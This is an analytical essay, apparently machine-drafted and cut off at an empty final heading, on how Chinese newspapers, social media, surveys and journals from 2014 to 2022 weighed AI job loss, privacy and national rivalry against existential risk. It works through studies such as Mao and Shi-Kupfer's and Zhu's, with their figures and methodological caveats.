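# Jobs, privacy, national competition and existential risk in Chinese discussion of AI, 2014–2022

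## The claim, the period and how attention to a risk is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of Chinese newspapers, social media and government policy in the second half of the 2010s. Chinese writers who discussed its dangers wrote about lost jobs, the collection of personal data, unfair algorithms and falling behind the United States. Some also discussed whether very advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. Commentators often say that Chinese discussion before 2023 focused on unemployment, privacy and national rivalry, and hardly mentioned extinction.

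The claim has been made in stronger and weaker forms. In Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI recalled that after the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT, some influential voices argued that China did not care about AI risks, or was unlikely to act on them. Lao Mein's forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (April 2023) was nearly as blunt. The pseudonymous author saw no Chinese research field in AI safety, despite more than five years of attempts to build one. One commenter objected that the post offered almost no evidence, such as articles from Chinese newspapers. Sheehan's *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) was more measured and placed extreme risks "on the margins" until ChatGPT appeared. The question was still current in 2026, when The New York Times' *Where Are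 China’s A.I. Doomers?* asked why people in China seem so much more optimistic about AI than people in the West.

None of these statements is based on a count of what Chinese people wrote between 2014 and 2022. Sheehan's, the most careful, is about scientists and policymakers rather than the wider public.

### Three versions of the claim

Taken literally, the claim is that existential risk was absent from Chinese discussion. One clear counterexample would refute it, provided the text is public, dates from before 2023 and deals with extinction or loss of control rather than AI ethics in general. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) listed as a myth the idea that China had "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety, citing a 2017 book from the research institute of the internet company Tencent. That rebuttal covers ethics and safety together, so it does not by itself show that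 anyone was discussing extinction. Better counterexamples come from Sheehan, who describes a 2021 paper on catastrophic risk co-written by the prominent computer scientist Gao Wen, and from *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021), which found social media users worrying before 2018 that AI might surpass and threaten the human race. The literal claim is therefore false, but people who say "nobody in China talked about it" probably mean that few did.

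The claim is that existential risk got a smaller share of attention than other risks. Testing it requires counting every risk by the same rules and stating clearly what the percentages are percentages of. If the claim is also that China was unusual, testing it requires a matching count from elsewhere. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, has pointed out that discrimination, privacy and employment dominated much of the discussion in the United States and Europe too. Mao and Shi-Kupfer likewise cite earlier research in which English-language media tended to concentrate on AI's economic impact. A small share for existential risk in China might therefore just reflect how AI was usually discussed.

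The strongest version of the claim is that attention to jobs, privacy or rivalry crowded out attention to extinction. Counts alone cannot establish this causal claim, but an experiment could. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the reverse worry, that talk of doomsday draws attention away from present problems. It involved three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, the digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained concerned about current harms.

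The result does not apply to China or to the opposite direction, but the same design could be used to study both. A researcher could show some Chinese readers articles about layoffs or American competition, show others neutral articles, and then ask both groups what worries them about AI. This would measure only the effect on readers, and crowding out could also happen in what gets published. A newspaper with a fixed number of pages has to leave out one article to print another, while a social media user can publish both, so crowding out is more plausible in print than online.

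### Terms

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects prominent, and it can promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Mao and Shi-Kupfer take the idea from the communication scholar Robert Entman. If a car factory replaces 300 welders with robots, the problem in a job-loss frame is 300 lost incomes, and the remedy may be retraining or slower automation. In a national competition frame, the problem is that foreign factories may automate sooner, and the remedy is more robots. An article can use both frames. If researchers count both, the shares of different frames can add up to more than 100%, and one frame's share can rise without another's falling.

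*Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The two overlap, but a system outside human control could do only limited damage, and someone in full control of a system could use it to kill enormous numbers of people.

*Strong AI* was the usual Chinese term of the period for AI at or above human level across all tasks. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed 1,032 people in China from May to July 2021. It defined the term to include both artificial general intelligence, which can complete every task that humans can, and superintelligence, which surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence. A search of Chinese texts for "artificial general intelligence" alone could therefore miss much relevant writing.

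*Salience* is how readily a concern comes up without prompting, not whether people agree with it when asked. Zeng and Sun asked respondents whether strong AI poses existential risks to humans, which tests agreement, and included an open-ended question about what risks it poses, which tests salience. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because both questions were on the same 13-question form and one may have influenced answers to the other. In replies to comments on the forum post, Lao Mein described an everyday form of agreement without salience, writing that AI safety was not a strange idea in China, but that people talked about it, thought it over briefly and mostly forgot it.

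### Where people wrote, and when

Four outlets supply most of the texts that researchers have studied or quoted.

WeChat is China's most popular social media app, with over 1.2 billion monthly users in 2020. Organisations and individuals use its public accounts to publish articles to subscribers. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that researchers, media outlets and technology companies wrote most of the public-account articles on AI ethics.

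Zhihu is a question-and-answer site similar to Quora. Its users are mostly educated, often work in technology or study computer science, and usually write as private individuals.

Government bodies, companies, celebrities and ordinary people post on Weibo, a microblogging site. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, separated institutional from ordinary users because the two groups write about AI so differently. One humour blogger on the site, whose mockery of AI failures appeared in translation in ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, has over 30 million followers.

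The People's Daily is the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and People's Daily Online is its website. Party journalists, officials and invited experts write for them, so their articles are good evidence of the leadership's message but not of readers' opinions.

None of these is representative of the Chinese public. They all leave out people who do not write online, and the state pays commentators to write some of the social media posts that look like private opinion. This is one form of *opinion guidance*, the party-state's practice of steering discussion by promoting messages rather than deleting them.

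The main dates are these:

- **November 2014:** The earliest posts in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's searches appear, on WeChat on the 24th and on Zhihu on the 28th.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- **May 2017:** AlphaGo beats China's Ke Jie, in a match that, as Herman recounts, the authorities barred websites from livestreaming.
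- **July 2017:** The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "2017 plan").
- **2019:** Chinese institutions publish the Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI.
- **August 2021:** China's legislature passes the Personal Information Protection Law.
- **30 November 2022:** The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

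The release of ChatGPT is a reasonable end point because the discussion changed quickly afterwards. Sheehan describes Chinese technical and policy discussion of AI safety speeding up in the first half of 2023. The change began earlier among experts. According to the executive summary of Concordia's *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), some leading figures voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, though they were exceptions, and more academics joined them after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

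### Counting attention

Most disagreements about how much attention a risk received result from the choice of denominator. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 articles about AI, of which 50 discuss some risk and 5 of those 50 discuss extinction. Extinction then accounts for 0.5% of AI coverage (5 ÷ 1,000) and 10% of risk coverage (5 ÷ 50). Both figures are correct, but they support very different headlines. The 0.5% is small mainly because 950 articles mention no risk, which reflects enthusiasm for AI. The 10%, compared with the figures for jobs and privacy, is the better measure of whether writers passed over extinction in favour of other dangers.

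Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", so their percentages describe writing explicitly framed as being about ethics. An article about layoffs or facial recognition that never used those terms was unlikely to be included, a limitation they acknowledge for facial recognition. They also recorded at most three reasons per text, counting hopes and fears together, so if an article raised six concerns, at least three went uncounted.

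Changes over time are even easier to misread. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 200 AI articles discuss extinction in one year and 30 of 600 do so a few years later. The share has halved, from 10% to 5%, although the number of articles on extinction has grown by half, because articles on other subjects grew faster, from 180 to 570. A falling share therefore does not prove that other subjects crowded out extinction. That would require some reason to think that more than 30 articles would have discussed extinction without the extra articles on other subjects. A fall in the number of articles on extinction would suggest crowding out more strongly, but censorship or a change of fashion could also cause it.

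Vocabulary is another source of error. Sheehan explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and that its uses range from the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in English to cybersecurity and the policing of political content. China's first regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations to stop politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content from spreading. Counting uses of *anquan* would therefore greatly exaggerate concern about extinction, while counting the word "extinction" would understate concern by missing writers who feared that machines would rule or replace people.

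Mao and Shi-Kupfer collected their texts through the search engines Sogou and Baidu, and say that they could not assess how the engines' algorithms had shaped the results. A later search also cannot retrieve a post that its author or a censor has already deleted. Such counts therefore measure what stayed online and what a search engine returned, which differs from what people originally wrote.

Surveys avoid that problem, but there are few good ones. Concordia judged the existing polls of Chinese opinion on advanced AI to be outdated, limited in participation and often imprecise in their questions. Zeng and Sun's respondents were mainly young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related subjects, along with people from other fields, and the researchers distributed the survey partly through their own WeChat contacts. Its results are therefore only weak evidence about people outside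 this educated and interested group.

### Three possible explanations

If extinction did receive less attention than jobs, privacy or rivalry with the United States, there are three main candidates for the reason.

Censorship may explain why existential risk received little attention, if authorities and platforms removed writing about AI's gravest dangers or made people afraid to produce it. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of today's Chinese debate to "control, not consent", while noting that complaints about job loss and scams can still appear. Official priorities are another possible explanation. The state had made AI a national goal, and journalists, companies and researchers may have followed its emphasis on growth and catching up. The third possibility is that ordinary people cared more about dangers close to their own lives than about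 human survival.

The New York Times uses versions of all three explanations to account for Chinese optimism in 2026, and all three could be true at once. The editor of a WeChat account in 2019, for example, might have had three reasons to turn down an essay on human extinction: a similar essay had disappeared the month before, the account's sponsors wanted stories about the booming AI industry, and the last piece on strong AI had found few readers. Any one of these would have been enough, and a researcher counting articles years later would find the same gap in each case.

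## How often Chinese articles and posts raised each risk

Three studies have tallied what Chinese authors wrote about AI before 2021. One covered AI articles of every kind on WeChat and People's Daily Online. The other two covered only writing about AI ethics, on social media and in academic journals. The general sample is overwhelmingly enthusiastic and the ethics samples are full of worries, so the results seem to conflict.

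### AI coverage in general, 2015–2018

In *Contested Chinese dreams of AI?*, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2022) studied 140,000 AI-related articles from 2015 to 2018. They treated People's Daily Online as representing the official view of AI and compared it with WeChat public accounts, where they expected writers to challenge that view.

Nobody can read 140,000 articles closely, so the researchers combined their own reading with a topic model, a statistical method that sorts many texts into themes by the words that occur together. They worked in four steps:

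1. They removed words that carry little information: common function words, words that occur in very few articles and words that occur in nearly all of them.
2. They ran the model with different settings. A topic model of this type cannot work out for itself how many topics there are, so they tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 80. They combined each with seven values of a parameter that controls whether a typical article mixes many topics or keeps to a few. For each number of topics, they kept the version with the most coherent topics, meaning those whose leading words best belonged together.
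3. The model gave every article a probability for each topic. For any one article, these probabilities add up to 1.
4. The researchers grouped related topics into frames. An article's probability for a frame is the sum of its probabilities for the topics in that frame.

Suppose an article scores 0.35 on investment, 0.20 on start-ups and 0.05 on factory robots, and these three topics make up an economic frame. The article's score for that frame is the sum, 0.60. The frame's average score over all the articles is its share of the coverage.

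That average differs from the share of articles that mention a risk. An average of 0.05 for a frame could mean that one article in twenty is entirely about it, or that every article gives it a twentieth of its space.

To measure tone, the researchers divided the number of positive words in each article by the number of negative words plus one. Adding one avoided division by zero when an article had no negative words. An article with 30 positive and 9 negative words scores 30 ÷ (9 + 1) = 3. The researchers called this score a risk ratio, after a measure epidemiologists use to compare two groups of people, and the name does not refer to the risks of AI.

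The measure is crude. An article that cheerfully predicts the end of office work can score as positive, and a report on a champion's defeat by a computer can score as negative. Adding 1 to the number of negative words also lowers the scores of short texts. Three positive and three negative words give 0.75, while 300 of each give almost 1. This second error makes coverage look more negative than it is, so it cannot explain the high level of optimism in the results.

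Writing about AI on WeChat was surprisingly similar to that on People's Daily Online. Government agencies, technology companies and other political and industry actors dominated the discussion, which was strongly positive and mostly about AI's economic potential, with little critical debate.

Zeng and colleagues had a frame for social and ethical questions, but they found no prevalent topic on People's Daily Online that belonged in it, so they could not calculate an average for that frame there. The site may still have published articles on AI ethics, because a topic model picks up only subjects large enough to form a topic. If 80 topics divided 140,000 articles evenly, each would hold 1,750 articles' worth of text, and a hundred articles on extinction would probably be absorbed into a larger topic.

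Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* reports that Chinese outlets have published dozens of critical investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work. These can matter a great deal to readers and regulators, but a few dozen articles would not visibly change averages over 140,000 either.

*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024), which compares Chinese and American attitudes to chatbots, takes the similarity between WeChat and People's Daily Online as evidence of official influence. It describes a "top-down pattern" that echoes the government's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Official influence is plausible, but the similarity alone does not show which source followed the other. Technology companies wrote much of the WeChat material, and those selling AI products had their own reasons to praise AI.

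### Writing about AI ethics on WeChat and Zhihu

Mao and Shi-Kupfer worked on a far smaller scale and coded every text by hand. Their WeChat searches returned 1,173 posts up to the end of 2020. They removed duplicates, promotions for books and events, and posts without text, as well as purely factual news reports, since they were interested in opinions. This left 395 articles. From 1,123 Zhihu threads, they kept 124 questions with three answers each, for a total of 372 posts.

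The two researchers first coded 20 random items from each platform, compared their results and reached agreement. They then coded the rest separately, apparently one platform each. If so, some of the difference between WeChat and Zhihu may come from how each researcher coded.

Academic researchers wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles, while government-affiliated organisations and party-state media wrote 6.1%. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3% of the posts, and authors with a government background wrote 0.8%.

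WeChat and Zhihu authors were both less positive about AI than the enthusiasts in the larger study. On WeChat, 27.1% of articles presented AI as a source of risks, 7.1% presented it as generally beneficial, 37.7% acknowledged both sides, and the rest gave no verdict. Zhihu authors took one side more often, with 38.7% stressing risks and 19.4% stressing benefits.

The table lists the concerns for which Mao and Shi-Kupfer give percentages in their text.

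| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 18.1% | 4.1% | Liability when AI fails, AI's moral and legal status, intellectual property |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% | Large-scale collection of personal and behavioural data |
| Bias | 16.1% | 4.7% | Prejudiced systems and discriminatory uses |
| Humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% | AI surpassing and threatening the human race; damage to human nature and relationships |
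| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% | Unequal access to AI, concentration of wealth and power |
| Employment | 8.0% | 11.7% | Loss of jobs |
| Autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% | Over-dependence on AI, manipulation of people |
| Opacity | 5.6% | 2.3% | Systems too complex to understand |
| **Sum of the eight** | **90.7%** | **53.6%** | |

On WeChat, responsibility, privacy and bias together account for just over half of the concerns. Humanity ranks fourth, well behind those three but ahead of employment.

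Another part of the study supports the low figure for employment, which would be surprising if Chinese discussion dwelt on unemployment. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also recorded the context in which each text discussed AI ethics. On WeChat, 45.1% of the articles were general or philosophical. Among specific fields, healthcare led with 11.6%, followed by autonomous vehicles with 9.1%. Labour came last with 4%, just below autonomous weapons with 5%. On Zhihu, 65.3% of the posts were general or philosophical, and labour was the leading specific field with 16.4%.

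The humanity category needs careful interpretation because it combines two different worries. Some writers feared that AI would become more intelligent and capable than humans and threaten the species. Others feared isolation, or the loss of compassion and the "human touch" in hospitals and schools.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer do not say how many texts were of each type. If more than 22% of the WeChat texts in the humanity category were of the gentler type, fears of a threat to the human race would fall below employment's 8%.

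However, some fears of powerful AI fall into other categories. On Zhihu, concerns about autonomy frequently involved strong AI with its own consciousness that could manipulate people, which is close to loss of control. Worry about powerful AI may therefore have been more common on Zhihu than the 9.1% for humanity suggests. Adding the 9.4% for autonomy gives 18.5%, more than employment, but that is far too high an estimate because both categories include other worries and one post could appear in both.

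### A problem with the Zhihu figures

Two of Mao and Shi-Kupfer's statements about Zhihu do not fit the percentages they report. They call employment, at 11.7%, the second most frequent concern on Zhihu, but none of the other seven figures in their text is higher. They also conclude that Zhihu authors emphasized society-wide concerns more than WeChat authors did, "especially concerns for the future of humanity", although that concern's share is slightly lower on Zhihu. This conclusion was not a slip, since Mao repeated it in a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in January 2022.

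The text mentions nine categories of concern but gives percentages for only eight. If the percentages are shares of all concerns, the ninth category accounts for the remaining 9.3% on WeChat and 46.4% on Zhihu. A category that large would explain why employment came second. But the researchers say their text covers the most frequent topics, and it would be very odd to leave out one that made up nearly half of the total on Zhihu.

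The 9.1% for humanity could also be a misprint. If humanity was the largest concern on Zhihu, employment would be second and the conclusion about humanity would make sense. Humanity and the missing category would then add up to 55.5%, if the other seven figures are right.

The Zhihu percentages could also be shares of hopes and concerns combined. The three hopes the researchers describe account for 26.4% on Zhihu, which would bring the total to 80% and leave a more believable 20% for the ninth category. This doesn't work for WeChat, where hopes and concerns already add up to 101.1% without the ninth category. But if each researcher handled one platform, they may have calculated their percentages differently.

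A different denominator would also make the emphasis on humanity less puzzling. If the printed figures for eight concerns are added up, humanity makes up 17% of the total on Zhihu (9.1 ÷ 53.6) and 11% on WeChat (10.3 ÷ 90.7). By that measure, Zhihu authors did stress humanity more than WeChat authors, though they stressed employment even more, at 22%.

The misprint explanation fits the researchers' own statements best, but the text does not confirm it. Either way, privacy was a much smaller concern on Zhihu than on WeChat, and employment was a larger one, as the separate figures for labour confirm. The ranking of employment and humanity on Zhihu is not reliable. If the percentages are shares of posts, the gap between 11.7% and 9.1% is about ten posts. Since the sample has three answers to each question, four questions about unemployment would be enough to produce that gap.

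The Zhihu figure is also an average over more than six years (2014–2020), and fears that AI would surpass and threaten humans were particularly common in Zhihu discussions before 2018. The figure therefore probably understates those fears in the early years and overstates them in the later ones. Mao and Shi-Kupfer do not give counts by year, so it is unclear whether people wrote fewer posts about a threat to humanity after 2017 or wrote more about everything else.

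### Why one study found enthusiasm and the other found worry

Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, suggested that the two studies differed because the researchers searched different platforms, or because discussion of AI ethics took off only after the earlier study had ended.

Different platforms can explain only part of the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies included WeChat articles collected through the search engine Sogou. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found concern on WeChat as well as Zhihu, with nearly four times as many WeChat articles stressing risks as stressing benefits.

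Timing may matter more, because the larger study stopped in 2018, while Mao and Shi-Kupfer continued to the end of 2020 and noticed a surge of academic papers on AI in healthcare that year. Splitting their WeChat articles at the end of 2018 would test this. If the earlier articles expressed as much worry as the later ones, timing would not explain the difference.

The most important difference is what the researchers searched for. Zeng and colleagues collected articles about AI in general, including coverage of product launches, investments and official speeches. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched only for writing about ethics and left out plain news. People usually write opinion pieces about ethics because something bothers them. The selection also changed who was speaking, with companies and political actors dominating the general sample and academics forming the largest group in the WeChat ethics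 sample.

The two samples also differ greatly in size. Even if all 1,173 WeChat posts on ethics had appeared between 2015 and 2018, there would have been fewer than one for every hundred articles in the larger study. The comparison is rough, partly because the larger study includes People's Daily Online, but it suggests how both findings can be right. Most Chinese writing about AI promoted it, and a small part, often by academics, dealt with its dangers.

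### Academic journals

Zhu searched CNKI, the main database of Chinese scholarship, for articles on AI ethics published from 2011 to 2020 in journals listed in an influential social sciences index. The search returned 328 articles, and Zhu reviewed the 262 that were relevant.

Of the 328 articles in the sample, 289 were from 2020, 36 from 2019 and only 3 from earlier years. The review therefore describes what scholars wrote after AI ethics had become fashionable, and it cannot show what they thought during AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. When Zhu repeated the search in January 2022, many new entries appeared, partly because journals sometimes delay sending their articles to the database.

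Zhu read each article line by line and marked every ethical issue in it. An article could have several, and the total was 745.

| Issue | Times recorded | Share of all 745 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | 13.3% |
| Equality, including bias | 95 | 12.8% |
| Human agency | 88 | 11.8% |
| Responsibility | 58 | 7.8% |
| Security | 50 | 6.7% |
| Freedom | 49 | 6.6% |
| Autonomy | 42 | 5.6% |
| Unemployment | 41 | 5.5% |
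| Legality | 39 | 5.2% |
| Transparency | 37 | 5.0% |

Human agency is the closest match to Mao and Shi-Kupfer's humanity category, and it is just as mixed. It includes the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI outgrows human understanding and control, as well as whether a person can marry an AI and whether an artificial general intelligence would count as a moral agent. These topics all challenge the central place of humans, but only some are about danger.

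Even so, agency came up more than twice as often as unemployment. It would fall below unemployment only if more than half of the 88 entries were about something harmless, such as robot marriage. Real events also drew scholars to the subject. Their most common example was AlphaGo, with 28 mentions, and they cited it as a reason to worry about human agency. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused users' personal data, was mentioned only 7 times.

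Zhu describes a group of scholars who concentrated on long-term questions about artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Some insisted that humans must remain at the centre. Others argued that Chinese traditions are less centred on humans, so Chinese people have less reason to fear AI as a moral agent. An article taking the second view discusses very advanced AI at length without treating it as a threat, but a count of the issues raised would group it with warnings.

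The sample also leaves out most of the people who build AI. Only 7 of the 262 articles had an author with a background in the hard sciences. The rest came from social scientists and philosophers, who may well be more drawn to questions about human nature than engineers are.

Scholars discussed foreign scandals more readily than Chinese ones. They cited Google 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21, while the most cited Chinese company, TikTok's owner ByteDance, was cited 8 times. They wrote very little about government uses of AI such as surveillance with facial recognition. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that most examples of biased AI on WeChat also came from abroad. Zhu wondered whether scholars were avoiding controversy or journals were rejecting criticism of domestic cases. A high count for privacy therefore does not show that writers were free to discuss every threat to it.

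The remedies proposed in the journals suited immediate problems. Zhu sorted them into nine groups, of which the most common were institutional reforms, such as ethics committees and audits of algorithms (73), and new laws (69). International cooperation was the least common (23). None of the groups was about slowing or limiting the development of advanced AI. Laws and audits could reduce some of the dangers of very powerful systems, but scholars who expected an imminent catastrophe would presumably have proposed stronger measures.

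WeChat authors likewise favoured laws and standards, which made up 31.2% of the recommendations Mao and Shi-Kupfer recorded there. On Zhihu, the most common advice (28.3%) was for people to improve themselves and adapt. One user recommended learning to program.

### Which version of the claim fits the counts

Whether existential risk received a smaller share of attention depends on which other risk one compares it with.

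The figures mostly support the claim about privacy. On WeChat and in academic journals, privacy came up more often than even the broad categories that include fears about humanity's future. But on Zhihu, users mentioned humanity about three times as often as privacy, going by the printed figures.

The counts do not show that unemployment dominated discussion of AI's dangers while questions about the future of humanity hardly came up. Concern for humanity came up more often than employment on WeChat, and human agency came up much more often than unemployment in the journals. On Zhihu, the order is uncertain. These categories are broad, so fears of extinction or loss of control alone must have been less common than the counts suggest, and they may have come up less often than job loss in all three sources.

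The ethics samples are almost no help in measuring how often Chinese writers discussed rivalry with the United States. None of the eight concerns with percentages in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's text is about falling behind another country. The closest category in Zhu is security, and nearly half of its 50 entries touched on national security, including arms races and propaganda by hostile powers. Writers who want China to overtake American companies are unlikely to call that an ethical question, so articles about rivalry would mostly be in the general sample.

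None of the three studies covers 2021 or 2022 or includes posts deleted before the search, and none has a matching count from another country.

There is little evidence that concern about one AI risk crowded out concern about others. In the general sample, AI's economic promise took up most of the space and left little room for criticism of any kind, including criticism about jobs and privacy. Within the ethics writing, the only sign that one worry may have displaced another is that takeover fears faded on Zhihu after 2017. Without yearly counts, though, this could equally be a change of fashion.

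## Job loss as an AI risk

Labour ranked first among specific fields in Zhihu posts on AI ethics and last in those on WeChat. Perhaps this is because many Zhihu users were thinking about their own job prospects, while the academics writing on WeChat were thinking about those of other people.

### Factory robots and forecasts

Factory robots made the risk of job loss concrete. Chinese researchers wrote of "machines replacing humans", and a 2022 study examined the fear of unemployment among manufacturing workers in Guangdong, a southern province full of export factories. But the robots had replaced few people. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a forecast that AI would eventually replace 77% of jobs in China, and a 2018 study, based on a survey of Chinese employers and workers, that put the actual rate of replacement at about 2.5%. The larger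 figure is more newsworthy, and Wu and colleagues say that most people learn about the subject from media reports.

The most prominent Chinese forecaster was Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. In 2017 he predicted that AI would displace 50% of jobs by 2027, as Ma (2024) recalled in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*. A book Lee co-wrote forecast that AI would take over about half of all jobs "in the near future", namely those needing less than five seconds of thought, according to Xing (2017) in *Shaping a smart world*.

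Lee later changed his forecast. In January 2019 he said on American television that machines would replace 40% of the world's jobs in 15 years, according to *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger, 2019). The same week, *Will an AI take YOUR job in 2019?* (China Daily, 2019) reported that he predicted the loss of half of all jobs over the same period. In under two years, the deadline for his 50% forecast had moved from 2027 to about 2034. China Daily's introduction said that such predictions had long since stopped being news.

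In 2024 Lee called the original forecast "uncannily accurate", when it still had three years to run. It looks very inaccurate as a forecast of jobs actually lost. In spring 2026, Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* described a weak labour market but nothing near mass unemployment.

### What respondents said about replacement

The state broadcaster CCTV and researchers at Tencent surveyed 8,000 people about AI, and TechNode (2018) reported the results that March. Asked whether AI threatened people's livelihoods, 31.7% said they already felt the threat and 50.6% expected it but had not felt it yet. The other 17.7% chose "no, people are the most important".

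In total, 82.3% saw a present or future threat, but the question was poorly designed. The only negative answer included a slogan, so respondents who simply thought their own jobs were safe could not say only that. The same respondents were also keen on AI, with 90% saying they would study it if given the chance and 90% willing to try a self-driving car.

Another Chinese survey, from 2019, found that about 46% of respondents worried to some degree about AI replacing them. Wu and colleagues compare this with nearly 30% in a 2015 American survey. They don't describe the samples or the questions, so the gap may have little to do with nationality.

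The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, surveyed 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. The respondents were mainly adult internet users in 20 cities, chosen by quota to match the make-up of the population. In *Cognition and Empowerment*, Yang and Zhang (2024) converted the respondents' agreement with various statements into scores out of 100. The table combines the scores for people aged 18–35 and over 35, weighted by group size.

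| Statement | July 2019 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| I am optimistic about AI | 75 | 65 |
| I worry about the harms of AI | 36 | 47 |
| I am anxious that I cannot keep up with technology | 44 | 51 |
| I worry that AI may replace my job | not reported | about 45 |

The scores measure average strength of agreement, so a score of 45 does not mean that 45% of people were worried. In 2019, the question closest to replacement was the one about keeping up, on which people without a degree scored 46.7 and graduates 38.6. Both groups were more anxious about falling behind than about AI's harms in general.

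In Yang and Zhang's scores for 2023, job replacement ranked slightly below general harms and clearly below failing to keep up. The scores therefore don't support Yang and Zhang's conclusion that unemployment is now what the public fears most about AI.

In one of the two large surveys, 82% of respondents saw a threat, while the other found fairly low worry. Both findings can be true, because someone can expect AI to threaten their livelihood one day without worrying much about it now.

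The wording of a forecast also affects how threatening people find it. In seven experiments, Wu and colleagues compared forecasts that only listed the affected sectors with forecasts that gave each sector's share, such as 77% of jobs, made up of 24% in services, 26% in manufacturing and 27% in agriculture. People felt less threatened when they saw the shares, even in an experiment where the total was larger. The researchers argue that readers treat each sector in a list as added evidence, but mentally average a set of percentages into a small figure.

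### What would happen to work

Mao and Shi-Kupfer found wide agreement on WeChat and Zhihu that AI would inevitably eliminate jobs. Writers there disagreed about how many new jobs would appear and whether people should want so much paid work.

Lee argued in a New York Times column in June 2017 that AI would cause large job losses. Zhang Zhiying (2017) summarised his argument in *李开复、马云所见略同* ("Kai-Fu Lee and Jack Ma think alike") for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the newspaper Global Times. Lee argued that AI learns from huge amounts of data in one field, such as loan repayments, and makes better decisions in that field than people do. He expected bank tellers, telephone sales staff, securities traders and even radiologists to lose their jobs first, followed by drivers, couriers and factory workers as AI learned to control vehicles and robots.

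Lee also expected new work. He and his co-author thought at least half of people should find positions working alongside machines. One of his examples was a carer with medical knowledge and a gift for talking to patients, who would work with a program that diagnoses cancer. This argument holds only if AI stays bad at dealing with people, laid-off drivers can become carers, and someone pays them.

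Some Zhihu users saw job loss as partly a benefit. They weighed the harm to individuals against the "progress of society" and the "liberation of the people" from tedious labour, which would leave time for creative activities or leisure. Others worried that people would become idle. One user accepted that automation raises productivity but asked whether people who lose their jobs end up with higher incomes.

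Lee said the money from automation would go to companies. He imagined Uber without drivers, Apple with far fewer workers, and a lender handling more than 30 million loan requests a year without human involvement. Zhihu users warned that a few powerful owners would use AI to exploit everyone else.

In 2019, one Zhihu user made a Marxist argument about job loss. The user argued that AI eliminates human labour, so workers lose their wages and can no longer buy what the machines produce. Capitalists need customers, so in this account they will hold AI at a level "not too high or too low". But if society abolishes capitalists and owns the machines in common, there will be enough for everyone. Wage labour will end, and people will work because they want to.

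The argument that capitalists would hold AI back is weak. Each company saves money by replacing its own workers, while the loss of those workers' spending hurts all companies, so each has little reason to stop first. A 2018 Chinese economics paper, which Yang and Zhang cite, used Marxist theory to argue, more pessimistically, that production tends to exclude human labour altogether, making unemployment permanent.

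The practical advice was much less radical. One of the Zhihu users who recommended self-improvement quoted the ancient strategist Sun Tzu on knowing your enemy. Lee called for training in whatever AI does badly. He considered a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, a good start but not enough, according to 36Kr's *李开复华盛顿邮报专栏* (2017), an article on his Washington Post column. Retraining can help one person get a job ahead of another, but it does much less if the total number of jobs is shrinking.

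### Why the frame spread easily

People can understand the risk of losing their jobs to AI without a theory of machine intelligence. Many Chinese families already knew what unemployment was like, because state-owned enterprises laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001. Chinese speakers can also describe a machine taking someone's job as snatching away their "rice bowl", meaning their livelihood.

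Officials could respond to job loss with existing tools, including training schemes, unemployment insurance, labour law and taxes, but no ministry had comparable measures for an AI that escapes human control. One reader of Sheehan's essay recalled that during the layoffs of the late 1990s the government rapidly expanded higher education, which kept young people out of the job market while older workers looked for jobs. By 2019, Chinese researchers were debating a tax on robots, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* (2026).

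Familiarity made job loss easy to discuss, but could also make the prospect less frightening. Sheehan suggests that China's leaders worried little about AI and jobs because they had lived through decades of upheaval that left most people much better off. Output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020. AI might have looked to them like another disruption that growth would take care of.

### Whether job worries displaced existential ones

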